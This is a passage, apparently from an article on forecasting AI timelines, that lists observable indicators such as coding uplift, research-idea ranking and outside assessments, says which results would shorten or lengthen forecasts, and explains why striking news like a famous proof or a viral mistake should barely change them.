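|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift, measured by experiment | Uplift minus 1 doubles in under five months | Uplift levels off well below 20 |
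| Ranking research ideas before anyone tests them | Models improve at it as fast as at coding | Rankings stall while coding improves |
| Unaided success on real work at AI companies | It catches up with benchmark horizons | The gap with benchmarks widens |
| Repeated attempts at one game or office job | Scores rise with practice | Scores stay flat |
| AI-generated hypotheses | More of them hold up when tested | They mostly recycle known ideas |
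| Outside assessments of AI companies | The speed-up grows beyond twofold | It falls back toward 1.3-fold |

Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that should make anyone with a long timeline reconsider: AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would shorten his own timeline if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled.

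The rows bear on different milestones. Flat scores on a repeated office job would be strong evidence that most cognitive work will be automated later, but weaker evidence that the Automated Coder will arrive later, since companies might work around poor memory in software engineering. If AI stopped improving at ranking research ideas, that would mainly delay the Superhuman AI Researcher.

Some striking news should barely change a forecast. Trends already lead forecasters to expect AI to prove famous theorems with a proof checker, so such a proof is weak evidence unless it comes much sooner than they predicted. A viral picture of a model miscounting mugs is equally weak evidence if later models usually count correctly. The mistake would matter more if it persisted through several releases and also caused errors in the agents' research.
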